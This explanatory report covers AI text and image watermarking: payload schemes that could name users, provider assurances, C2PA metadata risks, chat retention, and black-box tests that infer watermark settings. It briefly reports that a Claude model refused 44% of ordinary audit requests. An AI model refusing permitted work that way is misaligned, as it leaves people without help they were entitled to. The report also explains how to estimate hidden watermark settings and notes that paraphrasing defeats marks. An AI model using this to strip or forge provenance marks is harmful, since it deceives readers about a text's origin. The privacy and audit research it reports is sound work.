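Text can hold much less hidden data than an image, but recent methods fit a full user number into a few paragraphs. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to embed this data, called the payload, without changing the model's word probabilities. The software lays the candidate words along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The key and the preceding words determine a starting point on the line, the payload shifts that point by a fixed distance, and the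 software picks the word whose segment contains the shifted point.

Suppose "grey" occupies a line from 0 to 0.6, "overcast" occupies the rest up to 1, and the key gives the point 0.5. To encode a 0, the software moves the point forward by 0.25 to 0.75 and writes "overcast". To encode a 1, it moves the point forward by 0.75, wraps round to 0.25 and writes "grey". Across all possible starting points, "grey" still appears 60% of the time. A decoder with the key recomputes the starting point and checks which shift best explains the word in the text. One word is weak evidence, so the decoder adds up the evidence for each bit over the whole text. The method skips words that are nearly certain and puts up to three bits into the most uncertain ones.

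Guo and colleagues recovered all 30 bits of a payload from 95.8% of 200-token passages, mostly ordinary web text generated by a Llama 3 model. Their decoder estimated the word probabilities using a smaller model from the same family. With the original model, which a provider would have, the rate was 99.0%. For 36 bits, the rates were 91.7% and 97.2%. The best earlier method that also left the word probabilities unchanged recovered 30 bits only half the time.

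Thirty bits in 200 tokens can number a billion accounts, although the experiment tested payloads rather than real users. With the smaller decoding model, 4.2% of the passages produced a wrong number. If a provider had assigned 30-bit numbers to a billion accounts, nearly all of these errors would have pointed to a real customer. Decoding also returns a number for any text, so a provider would need a separate test to determine whether the text was watermarked.

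With an 18-bit payload and error repair switched off, the full message survived in 85% of passages after 10% of the tokens were randomly replaced, but in only 38% after a program paraphrased the text. After four stronger rewriting methods, it survived in between 9% and 23%. Guo and colleagues point out that the surviving bits can still narrow the list of candidates. If 20 bits of a 30-bit user ID are reliable, about 1,000 of a billion accounts remain, few enough to compare with other evidence.

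*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a key and does not change the model's word probabilities. The software generates up to 50 versions of each sentence and uses a separate language model to measure how strongly each version concentrates on a few topics or features. The user's key sets a target value for each sentence, and the software keeps the version whose value is closest to the target. The detector compares the sequence of values in a text with the sequence that each candidate key would produce.

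At the default length of ten sentences, each up to 20 tokens, this method identified the right user more than 90% of the time among 1,024 users and 75% of the time among 8,192. Yu and colleagues stress that they held the length fixed and that longer texts could distinguish more people. The method is far from being able to distinguish a billion users, but it needs only ordinary access to a model, so a company that builds a writing tool on another firm's model could add its own user mark without that firm's help.

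| Study | Content | Users or payload | Result on unedited content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Images of 128 × 128 pixels | 100,000 users | Right user more than 94% of the time, even for the worst-placed user |
| Guo and colleagues | Text of 200 tokens | 30 bits, enough for a billion users | Exact payload 95.8% of the time, or 99.0% with the original model |
| Yu and colleagues | Text of up to 200 tokens | 1,024 users | More than 90% accuracy |
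| Yu and colleagues | Text of up to 200 tokens | 8,192 users | 75% accuracy |

Jiang and colleagues also applied their method to 250-word passages from Wikipedia with up to 100,000 users. Paraphrasing reduced attribution to nearly zero until they retrained the decoder on paraphrased text.

### Testing the providers' assurances

The providers that watermark text say they do not use the watermark to identify users. Anthropic states that its watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", and that no one could recover information about the user from the mark or its key. This is correct if all users share one key, the watermark has no payload, and Anthropic does not later change either.

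Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular and says it can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. This wording is consistent with a single key for all customers, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly promise that. Nemecek and colleagues pointed out that no external test can confirm it.

Access to the detector would help only a little in finding out whether customers have separate keys. Anthropic lets selected enterprises use it to check their own Claude output. If there is one key, their detector must also recognise text that Claude wrote for other companies, so a failure to recognise that text would be evidence of separate keys. Success would be inconclusive, because the detector might be trying many keys.

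Anthropic bases its watermark on the published SynthID-Text method, which is zero-bit, meaning it carries no payload, but Anthropic uses its own version. Outsiders can't rule out a payload by inspecting the text, for cryptographic reasons. PURA is a practical example. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text with their payload, and it was right 50.23% of the time, about the same as chance.

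The European Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed in July 2026, offers some protection against identifying users, because hiding a user number in the watermark would breach its rule on what detectors must report. Giving each user a separate key might not breach that rule, since each text would still contain only a zero-bit mark.

An assurance published in August 2026 can't stop Anthropic from later introducing user keys through a software update, and readers would see no difference in the text. The change would affect only new output, because existing text keeps the mark it was generated with. People who rely on the assurance would have to trust Anthropic to announce the change.

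An independent auditor with access to the sampling software and the stored keys could check how many keys there are and whether the watermark carries a payload on the day of the audit. Repeated audits could cover later changes. Without audits, users have to rely on the company's word and on the legal and commercial consequences it would face if caught lying. Guesses from outside are a poor substitute. For example, the United Nations University inferred from published research that Claude's watermark probably used a green list, and labelled this as informed speculation, but Anthropic says it uses the SynthID-Text approach.

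The assurance is also limited to Anthropic's watermark. It does not cover account records, chat histories, or marks that another company might add to Claude's answers in its own product, as the SAEMark method would allow.

OpenAI says its detector does not name the user, but this doesn't rule out a watermark that identifies the user, because the detector's output could omit information that OpenAI can read internally. Google's SynthID-Text is open source (InfoQ, 2026), so anyone can verify that the published method has no payload. The code doesn't show how many keys Google uses in Gemini or how it assigns them.

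### The precedent of printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers hide an identifier on every page they print, in a faint pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers introduced the dots to help governments trace counterfeit money, and most buyers did not know about them. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, decoded the pattern used by one Xerox series and published the result.

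The dots attracted attention again in 2017, when the news site The Intercept published scans of a secret report from the US National Security Agency. Outside researchers found the dots in the scans and read off the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The FBI had already arrested Reality Winner, a contractor who had leaked the report. In its court filing, the FBI did not mention the dots. It said an internal audit had found that six people printed the document, and that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site from a work computer.

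Printer tracking dots contain no names, so like a user number in a watermark, they identify a person only when combined with other records. They also show that an identifier introduced to fight one crime can help trace people for other reasons. Researchers found the dots with magnification and blue light, and once they understood the pattern, anyone could read it. A well-designed text watermark, by contrast, has no visible pattern, and only the key holder can decode it.

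### The dispute over tracing users

Researchers developed these methods to trace serious abuse. Jiang and colleagues cite political deepfakes and propaganda that people distribute anonymously. A watermark that only shows that AI made a deepfake does not identify who ordered it, whereas a user mark would let the provider ban a repeat offender or help the police. Yu and colleagues cite misinformation and copyright infringement. Guo and colleagues want to support accountability, internal audits and compliance, including when insiders misuse a model their organisation runs privately.

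User marks could also help protect privacy. A provider that wants to trace harmful text could use them instead of logging every conversation, keeping only a list of keys or numbers. Yu and colleagues describe this as attribution without storing sensitive content. The benefit depends on the provider deleting its logs of conversations. Unlike a log, which the provider can erase, a mark remains in every copy of the text.

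Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, opposes marks that identify users because they could expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Those who have a model produce their whole text would be especially easy to trace. An activist might ask a model to translate a statement into English, and Anthropic notes that a translation carries the watermark in full because the model chooses every word. A whistleblower might ask for a complete rewrite so that colleagues won't recognise their style, but if the mark identified users, it would be a stronger clue to the whistleblower's identity than their style was. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a filmmaker who anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing, though the danger in that case comes mainly from file metadata.

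Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with privacy and propose that only trusted parties, such as the provider or a designated authority, should be able to read the watermarks. This would keep strangers from identifying a user, but it would not protect a dissident from a government that can compel the provider to cooperate, or an employee from an employer that runs the model itself. An internal audit meant to catch an insider could use the watermark to identify a whistleblower as easily as a fraudster.

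The two sides also disagree about who would get caught. People who plan serious abuse have reason to paraphrase their text or use an open model without a watermark, and the rewriting experiments suggest they would often escape. Those who don't know about the mark would remain easy to trace. This weakens the case for marking every user's text, although a provider might still catch some careless offenders.

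Even a correct match identifies an account rather than a person. Several people may share the account, a thief may have used it, or the account holder may have generated a text that somebody else altered and published. Someone might also have forged the mark to frame the account holder. A match could justify looking for further evidence, but by itself it would be a weak basis for punishing someone.

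## Identification through file metadata and provider records

An investigator can sometimes trace a picture or a letter to a person even though its watermark contains nothing about them. The file may include a signed record with a name in it, or the provider may still have the conversation in which its model wrote the text. Even when nobody can find a name, a watermark can reveal that the writer used AI, which they may have wanted to keep private.

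### What a C2PA record contains

A C2PA record consists of statements called assertions, such as which camera took a photograph or which edits someone made. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that software lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim, and bundles everything into a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. When another program edits the file, it normally adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier ones, so the record becomes a history of the file.

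Only a few parts are compulsory. The table draws on the specification and on C2PA's guidance for software makers.

| Part of the record | Compulsory? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software created the file or opened an existing one | Yes | AI generation, through a code for the type of source |
| Digest of the file's contents | Yes | Whether this is the exact file that the software signed |
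| Signature and certificate | Yes | The tool, or the company behind it |
| Trusted time stamp | No | When the record already existed |
| Thumbnail | No | What the file looked like at signing |
| Capture device details | No | The camera or phone |
| Ingredients | When the file builds on other material | Earlier versions and their own records |
| Identity assertion | No | A name, account or organisation |

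Ingredients can reveal more than the user expects. If someone crops a bystander out of a photograph, the ingredient record for the original may still contain a thumbnail that shows the bystander. C2PA also allows an ingredient to describe the inputs to a generative model, including the prompt.

OpenAI says it leaves prompts out of its records, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they leave out the user's identity. A name is therefore more likely to come from other software that handles the file before or after the AI does.

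A screenshot of a picture normally loses its C2PA record, but someone who finds the screenshot can sometimes recover it. C2PA lets creators store a copy of the record in an online repository. An invisible watermark in the picture can carry the identifier of that copy, or software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for the nearest match. The identifier may be a meaningless number, but it leads to a person if the stored record names one. C2PA's guidance describes this storage as opt-in and recommends that repositories let creators remove records or choose which ones the public can search.

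### How a name gets into the file

The maker of the camera or software normally signs a C2PA record. According to a presentation by LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the signing certificate is evidence of the tool used and doesn't identify the user. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that, since version 2.0, the standard has barred explicit personal information from the assertions that the coalition itself controls.

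An extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), adds names to the metadata. Its *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an extra statement with which someone proves control of a digital identity and declares their role in making the file. A photo can then carry the camera's signature as evidence of the capture and the photographer's credential as evidence of authorship.

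Many creators want their names attached to their work because it protects their credit. In November 2025, Adobe let users of a test version of its video editor Premiere sign their work with a name verified through LinkedIn and link their social media accounts (Crossman, *Now in Beta*, 2025). The danger is that people may not realise what they have attached. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group that reviewed C2PA in 2025, told Fortune (2025) that many people take C2PA for a content label and overlook the "layers of identifiable information" it may hold.

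### The WITNESS scenarios

In July 2026 WITNESS published the most detailed account of this danger, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. It uses seven fictional adversarial scenarios to illustrate what the technology would permit, and about thirty experts reviewed it. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) groups the possible causes of harm into misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture and failures of implementation.

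One of them, which Techdirt reproduces, concerns a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA-enabled software. During installation she enters her name, email address and country. The software attaches her account details to every exported file through the CAWG extension, and the switch that turns this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She exports the clip, which contains her name, and submits it anonymously to a press freedom group abroad.

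That scenario involves no AI. Marking laws are still relevant because they push software makers to adopt the same infrastructure for AI content, and that infrastructure also handles every other kind of content.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation films evidence of war crimes and keeps all names out of the C2PA record, but the record still contains the tool's signature. In safer regions, the organisation uses the same tool and signs its work with its own name, so its public archive links it to the tool. Suppose the tool has 50,000 users worldwide, but only three groups use it in the conflict area. A hostile government that knows which groups work there could narrow the candidates to three, or to one, without any secret data. Services that index C2PA records would make the search easier.

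WITNESS also warns about patterns across many files. Each of a photographer's records may show only a place, a time or a device number, but a state that collects months of them could map the photographer's movements. A government could also require people to verify their names before publishing. C2PA's rules don't prohibit this, and the technology would not have to change. Checking a file can also create a record, separate from the information in the file.

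In 2012, while the software entrepreneur John McAfee was avoiding the Belizean police, a magazine published a photograph of him whose standard metadata placed him in Guatemala. WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA* cites the case, which predates C2PA. The case supports the claim that people publish revealing metadata by accident, but it doesn't show how often Content Credentials will expose anyone.

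### C2PA's safeguards and their limits

C2PA's guiding principles would forbid the filmmaker's software. They require tools to explain what they record, obtain informed consent and let users choose which identity appears, if any. They also require the standard to let people permanently remove sensitive information before sharing a file, as long as the removal is visible to later users.

But the principles guide the standard's design, and the specification only "strongly encouraged" software makers to give users control over certain data. The filmmaker's safety therefore depends on the defaults her software's maker chooses.

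*Due Diligence Actions*, which predates the WITNESS report, answers part of the criticism by pointing out that C2PA is voluntary and that its workflows require no sensitive information. Both points can hold in the scenarios, where a law, a distributor or a default setting introduces the name. The dispute is therefore about who should prevent such uses. The two organisations are closer than this dispute may suggest. Jacobo Castellanos, lead author of the WITNESS report, co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*, and C2PA based its own harm assessment partly on earlier work by WITNESS.

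The tool signature is harder to fix, because a C2PA record must have a signature. The organisation could strip the whole record, but then it would lose the proof of authenticity it wanted. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) looks for a way to keep both privacy and proof of authenticity. He describes a photographer who wants to prove that a picture comes from a news agency without being named, and an agency that doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, since a government could compel it to. Existing signing methods range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In this example, even a fully anonymous signature would disclose the agency, so it would protect the photographer only if the agency had enough photographers in the area.

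### Matching a text to a stored conversation

Plain text has no metadata that could name the user, but the provider may have kept the conversation that produced it. A long passage is nearly always unique to one conversation. If the model's word choices average half a bit of entropy per token, a 100-token passage contains 50 bits, so another user who sent the same prompt would have about a one in 2⁵⁰ chance (one in a quadrillion) of receiving the same words.

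The provider could find the passage by indexing its stored answers on short runs of words, much as a search engine indexes web pages. A 300-word letter contains 296 overlapping runs of five words. Some, such as "I look forward to hearing", appear in many conversations, so the search would give more weight to rare ones. The stored answer that shares the largest number of rare runs with the letter is the likely source.

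This search still works after a good deal of editing. If somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random, about 24% of the five-word runs survive (0.75⁵), leaving around 70 in a letter of this length. A few dozen rare runs in common would be hard to explain by chance. Similar editing prevents OpenAI's watermark detector from finding the mark in most passages, so an edited text can lose its watermark and still match the provider's records. After a thorough paraphrase, comparing word runs no longer works, and the provider would have to compare meanings, which many unrelated texts share.

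A provider could do the same search with a content fingerprint of each run instead of the stored text, but the fingerprint would identify the user only if the provider kept an account number with it.

A match in a provider's records does not always identify the sender. The recipient of an anonymous letter might paste it into a chatbot and ask for a summary, which would put the same words in the recipient's history. The provider therefore has to search only what its model wrote and check which conversation came first. If another company built its product on the model, the provider's records may identify only that company, which would then have to search its own records.

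### How long records last, and who can demand them

How long providers keep chats varies widely by company and account type. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to keep ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them and then erase them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. That year, Anthropic began keeping chats for five years for consumers who allowed it to train on them, and kept its 30-day period for those who did not. Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default. Business customers could often negotiate shorter retention or none at all. Stanford researchers who reviewed the privacy policies of six large American developers found that some kept chats indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026).

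A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chat output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The duty to keep new data ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The newspaper wanted evidence of copying and was not trying to identify users.

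Criminal investigators can ask AI providers for users' names. In the United States, they can generally obtain basic account details with a subpoena and need a warrant for the contents of messages. In a case that became public in October 2025, a warrant required OpenAI to disclose who had entered two particular prompts. The suspect had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared the prompts in a chat with an undercover agent.

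The suspect in that case had told investigators which company to ask, so they didn't need a watermark. With an anonymous letter, investigators can use a watermark to identify the company. Without one, police might have to approach every large provider, and a judge might refuse such a speculative request. A positive result from Anthropic's detector gives police a reason to approach Anthropic specifically. A file's signed record may narrow the search further by supplying a time.

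Any other identification depends on records that providers kept before they had to watermark anything. A provider can search its own logs for a suspicious text without a watermark, and if it has already deleted the conversation, a watermark won't help it identify the user. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected to Anthropic's announcement, citing "data retention" and a right to thoughts without a digital trail. His objection applies mainly to stored chats, which would remain even if the watermark were removed.

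### Exposing the use of an assistant

A teacher, employer or editor who finds a mark on a text learns that its author used AI. They may hold that against someone with a good reason for using it, and may not care which account produced the text. Techdirt objects that a yes-or-no mark puts such people, for example those with disabilities or those writing in a second language, in the same category as people who use AI to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raises the same problem for press officers who write a release themselves and have Claude tidy or translate it.

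Anthropic replies that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A proofread text consists almost entirely of the person's own words, which leaves "very little (if anything)" to mark. The green-list arithmetic from earlier supports this for short texts. Suppose the model chooses a share f of the T tokens in a text, 65% of those are green, and the person's own words are green half the time. The average score is then

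z = 0.15fT / √(0.25T) = 0.3f√T

For an essay of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of words the model chose | Average score z | Chance that the detector flags the essay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 3% (light proofreading) | 0.28 | about 2% |
| 10% | 0.95 | about 8% |
| 30% (heavy editing) | 2.85 | about 70% |
| 100% (translation or full rewrite) | 9.49 | nearly 100% |

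Anthropic uses a different method, so its figures will differ. The formula also shows why Anthropic's assurance depends on length. If a model wrote 10% of a 20,000-token thesis and the student wrote the rest, the average score would be 4.24. Unmarked text reaches that score about once in 100,000 tries, so a detector could find the mark.

The assurance also gives the least protection to writers who need the most help. When a fluent writer has Claude check the commas, the text carries almost no signal. Someone who writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate the draft gets a fully marked text, and so may a writer with dyslexia who dictates rough notes and asks for finished paragraphs. These writers may have to disclose their first language or disability to explain the mark, even though the mark itself reveals neither.

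A watermark can't show whether a text reflects a person's own thinking, because a translation of someone's own argument carries as strong a mark as an essay that the model invented. Supporters of marking argue that readers should be able to tell the difference, a view *The Next Web* attributes to Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot separate writing from heavy editing, and OpenAI says its signals do not show how much a person contributed. A university that treats a positive result as proof of cheating would be drawing a conclusion that neither company supports.

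File credentials don't offer even the partial protection that proofread text has, because software attaches them to the whole file no matter how few words the AI changed. PDFs exported from supported OpenAI tools carry a C2PA record, and anyone can check these files on OpenAI's website. A student could write every word of an essay, have ChatGPT turn it into a PDF, and hand in a file that records OpenAI's involvement.

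## What a watermark reveals about the model

A company may not want outsiders to know whose model its product runs on, and the model's developer may not want them to learn how it works. A watermark could disclose four kinds of information: the model's provider or version, the watermark's settings, the sampling settings that control how the model picks words, and the model's architecture and weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A watermark can clearly reveal the provider, and researchers have inferred watermark settings from outside. There is little evidence on sampling settings, and the work on weights is mostly theoretical.

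### The supplier behind a product

Suppose a start-up sells a legal assistant and claims to have built the underlying model, but the assistant actually sends its questions to Claude through Amazon's cloud. Its answers would normally carry Anthropic's watermark, because Anthropic applies the mark at the model level, whichever product the text comes from. Media organisations can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, and a journalist with access could check a few pages of the assistant's answers for the mark. Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic offers no option to turn the watermark off. However, the mark may be unreliable on six older models if the start-up changes the default sampling settings.

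Files can reveal the supplier to more people. If the start-up uses a platform that includes Claude's file generation, the PNG and JPEG files it produces carry a signed record that anyone can read with Anthropic's free checking tool.

A positive result does not prove that the start-up lied. The company might run its own model and use Claude only to translate or polish the answers. It might also have trained its model on text from Claude, which can leave a trace of the watermark.

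Readers can infer little about a model's supplier from the absence of a watermark. Southern reported that companies building on OpenAI's programming interface get watermarked text only if they ask for it. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), which reviewed developers' disclosures about each model, found that Google's public statements covered only the Gemini app and website in September 2026. Text from a product built on Gemini through Google's programming interface might therefore have had no watermark.

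A watermark can also reveal the model's version, but only if versions use different keys. Anthropic lists 19 marked versions of Claude. If each had its own key, Anthropic could identify the version by testing a text against all 19. If the detector reported the version, a customer could discover that a product advertised as using the newest model was using an older one. The version would also help to date a text. Claude Fable 5.1 dates from 28 August 2026, so a match with a key used only for that model would show that the text was no older than that.

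### Tests for a watermark and its settings

Now that EU law requires marking, a watermark's presence is rarely secret. Providers still keep most of its settings to themselves, including how strongly the mark tilts word choices, how many preceding tokens it uses and how many keys there are. These details can help someone remove or forge the mark.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed tests that require only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. Their test for green lists relies on the fact that the list depends on the last few tokens and on nothing before them. The tester has the model end a sentence with one of four fruits, and varies both the opening of the sentence and the tokens just before the fruit, called the context. An unmarked model may favour plums after some openings and pears after others. In a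 marked model, a given context also shifts the odds of plums by about the same amount after every opening:

log-odds of plums = a + s(c) + noise

Here a is the model's own preference for plums, and s(c) is the watermark's shift after context c, which is zero in an unmarked model. If plums are the only green fruit, the shift is δ/T, where δ is the green-list bonus and T is the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. To judge whether a pattern could be due to chance, the test shuffles the results 10,000 times and counts how often an equally consistent pattern appears.

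A different test looks for watermarks that take their random numbers from a fixed list of keys and start each response at a random place in the list. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same answer, so a list of n keys allows at most n different answers. After q queries, the expected number of different answers is

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^q)

For 1,000 queries, this gives about 251 different answers with 256 keys and about 791 with 2,048 keys. An unmarked model asked to begin a story would give close to 1,000.

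Their last test is for watermarks that switch off when a context repeats. It compares the model's choices in new contexts with its choices in repeated ones.

| Watermark tested for | Answers needed | Average cost | Detected when present | False alarms on unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | about 9,000 | under $3 | 54–100% of runs | 0–5% |
| Fixed list of keys | 1,000 | under $0.30 | 100% | 0–10% |
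| Switched off in repeated contexts | 150 | under $0.10 | 56–100% | 1–10% |

Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their detection rates use a nominal false-alarm limit of 5% and vary with the model and the strength of the watermark. The green-list rates cover the five Mistral and Llama models. The test was less reliable on Qwen2-7B, where a typical run missed two of the eight green-list settings.

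Once the test had found a green list, the same answers were enough to estimate δ/T. Another 5,000 queries gave the correct number of preceding tokens for the basic green-list method on all three models tried. Gloaguen and colleagues could not estimate the share of the vocabulary on the green list. For fixed lists of keys, their estimates ranged from 256 to 259 when the true length was 256, and from 1,831 to 2,107 when it was 2,048.

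The green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B, but only when the controlled context was exactly as long as the watermark's. Gloaguen and colleagues applied their three tests to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark. None of the companies behind these models had said that they watermarked those services, so the result does not show whether the tests would work on a commercial watermark.

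#### One test for many methods

In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) designed a single test for many kinds of watermark. The model writes a short, irrelevant string and then answers a question. If the model is watermarked, the string helps determine the random numbers used to generate the answer. The tester measures how the answers change from one string to another, and checks whether the change is the same for similar questions. The similarity between these changes should be close to 0 without a watermark, and can reach 1 with one.

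Across nine models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.03 without a watermark, 0.42 with a green list and 0.85 with Aaronson's method. Aaronson's method was the easiest to detect even though it is distortion-free, because the test measures the effect of the one key in use rather than the average over all keys. About 1,000 answers were enough to detect watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens. A version of the test that also detects watermarks that use a fixed list of keys needed 10,000.

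Providers can make these tests harder by choosing at random from several keys. With eight keys, the similarity in one version of Liu and colleagues' test fell from 0.34 to 0.16, compared with 0.04 for an unmarked model. But the provider's detector became worse at recognising rewritten text. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, dropped from 0.84 to 0.70. A small pool of keys may also offer little protection, since Gloaguen and colleagues still detected green lists that used three keys.

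Researchers have since looked for watermarks in individual texts. In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to amplify traces of a watermark, then measure how closely the text resembles watermarked output. An independent auditor could use such a test without the provider's key.

### An audit of Claude

The researchers who developed these tests had added the watermarks themselves, so they knew what the tests should find. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the green-list test to Claude, whose settings are not public. In September 2026, the test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic had said that the model was watermarked.

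One possible reason is a rule in SynthID-Text that leaves a token unmarked if the same context has occurred before. The test has the model copy a sentence from the prompt. If Anthropic's software counts the prompt as earlier text, every context in the test is a repeat, and the test measures only unmarked choices. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that counting the prompt this way is enough to hide a working watermark from the test. Whether Anthropic's software does this is unknown.

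In a redesigned test, Claude assembled a 40-digit number itself and then chose a fruit, with only the last digit differing between contexts. On Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the model's most frequent fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. The share varied by only 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, two older models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

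Desyatirikov nevertheless recorded the result as inconclusive. Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others, which broke a condition set before the test. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points, so a model's own tendencies can produce a large variation.

By November Anthropic listed the two older models as marked, which allowed a comparison of the same models before and after.

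| Model | Month | Listed as marked | Variation between contexts | Correlation with Fable 5.1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 points | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 points | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 points | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 points | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 points | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 points | 0.78 |
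| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 points | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence. The prompts and the model's name stayed the same, no requests were refused, and the variation nearly quadrupled after Anthropic listed the model as marked. The pattern also became more like Fable 5.1's, with the same digits raising or lowering the odds of the same fruit. With nine contexts, a correlation as strong as 0.53 arises by chance about one time in seven, but one as strong as 0.86 only about three times in a thousand.

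Different keys should produce unrelated patterns, so the resemblance suggests that Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 share keys. If they do, the watermark identifies Claude but not the version. Desyatirikov compared models rather than customers, so the audit does not show whether all customers share keys.

Haiku 4.5 does not fit this explanation, because its pattern hardly changed after marking. Anthropic warns that the watermark on that model may be unreliable with non-default sampling settings, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. Only Anthropic's detector could prove that a particular answer carried the mark, and Desyatirikov had no access to it.

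The audit revealed little about the watermark's settings. If the variation on Fable 5.1 comes from a watermark, the mark uses at most 14 preceding tokens, and Anthropic does not choose a new key for every request, though it could still be choosing from a small pool of keys.

### Sampling settings

Before turning a model's scores into probabilities, the software divides them by the temperature. A low temperature makes likely words even more likely, and a high one gives unusual words a better chance. A company that has spent months tuning its product may prefer to keep this setting private.

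A green-list watermark could help to reveal a model's temperature. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate the watermark's bonus divided by the temperature, so anyone who knows the bonus can work out the temperature. If the bonus is 2 and the estimate is 2.5, the temperature is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. An outsider who knows neither value cannot separate them this way.

Detector scores can also carry information about sampling. In Aaronson's method, the detector gives every token a score that averages 1 in unmarked text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, which presents a watermark from Meta based on this method, give a lower limit for the average total score S of a marked text with n tokens:

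average S ≥ n + (π²/6 − 1) × H

H is the total entropy of the model's word choices, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose marked texts of 400 tokens score 500 on average. H can then be at most (500 − 400) / 0.645, or about 155, which is 0.56 bits per token. A low value could mean that the temperature was low or that the subject left few choices of words. A detector that reports only yes or no would reveal much less.

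A missing watermark can be a weaker clue. If a detector finds no mark in a long, unedited text known to come from one of the six older Claude models with the less reliable mark, one possible explanation is that someone changed the sampling settings.

Models can also leak such information without a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naseh and colleagues that recovered the sampling methods of unwatermarked models.

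### Weights and architecture

For a single response, there is a simple argument that a distortion-free watermark reveals nothing about the weights. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the unmarked model answers prompt x with response y, and Pₖ(y | x) the probability when the software uses key k. A watermark that is distortion-free for whole responses satisfies

average over k of Pₖ(y | x) = P(y | x)

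Someone without the key is therefore exactly as likely to see any given response as they would be without a watermark. If they are comparing two guesses about the model's weights, the response supports one over the other to the same degree whether or not it is marked, so the watermark adds no evidence. The response still reveals something about the model, as any output does.

The argument works only if the equation holds for the entire response. Sander and colleagues point out that Aaronson's basic method guarantees only that each token has the right probability. If a phrase recurs within a response, the method reuses the same random numbers, so the token choices are no longer independent. The solution is to leave a token unmarked if it follows a repeated context.

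#### Many responses under one key

This guarantee does not cover responses that share a key, and similarities between them can reveal the watermark. But the provider chooses the key independently of the weights, so a pattern caused by the key does not by itself reveal anything about the weights.

Reusing a key can make a model harder to study. An outsider might ask the same question 1,000 times to estimate the probability of each answer. With Aaronson's basic method and a single key, all 1,000 answers would be identical. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. These points suggest that watermarks leak little about the weights, but they don't prove it for every watermark and set of prompts.

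#### Watermarks that change the probabilities

Green lists change the model's word probabilities, so the argument about distortion-free watermarks does not apply to them. In the earlier example, the bonus raised the probability of "grey" from 50% to 88%. An outsider who didn't know about the watermark would overestimate the model's preference for "grey".

The bonus could also make some words the model rarely produces easier to observe. A green word whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7% appears about seven times in 1,000 answers instead of once. An outsider would have to separate out the watermark's effect to recover the original probability, and knowing that probability would still fall far short of knowing the model's weights.

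#### Image watermarks that depend on the generator

Some image watermarks are more closely tied to the model. Diffusion models, which many image services use, start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. In *On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking in the Era of Gen-AI*, Ren, Yang and colleagues describe methods that place a pattern in the starting noise. The detector finds the pattern by working backwards from the finished picture to estimate that noise. Other methods add a watermarking module to the generator or adjust its weights through training.

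The argument for text applies to images only if the watermark leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. Watermarking by fixing a pattern in the starting noise, or by retraining the generator, can change that distribution. A picture might then reveal something about the watermarking method, but this would be far from enough to recover the generator's weights.

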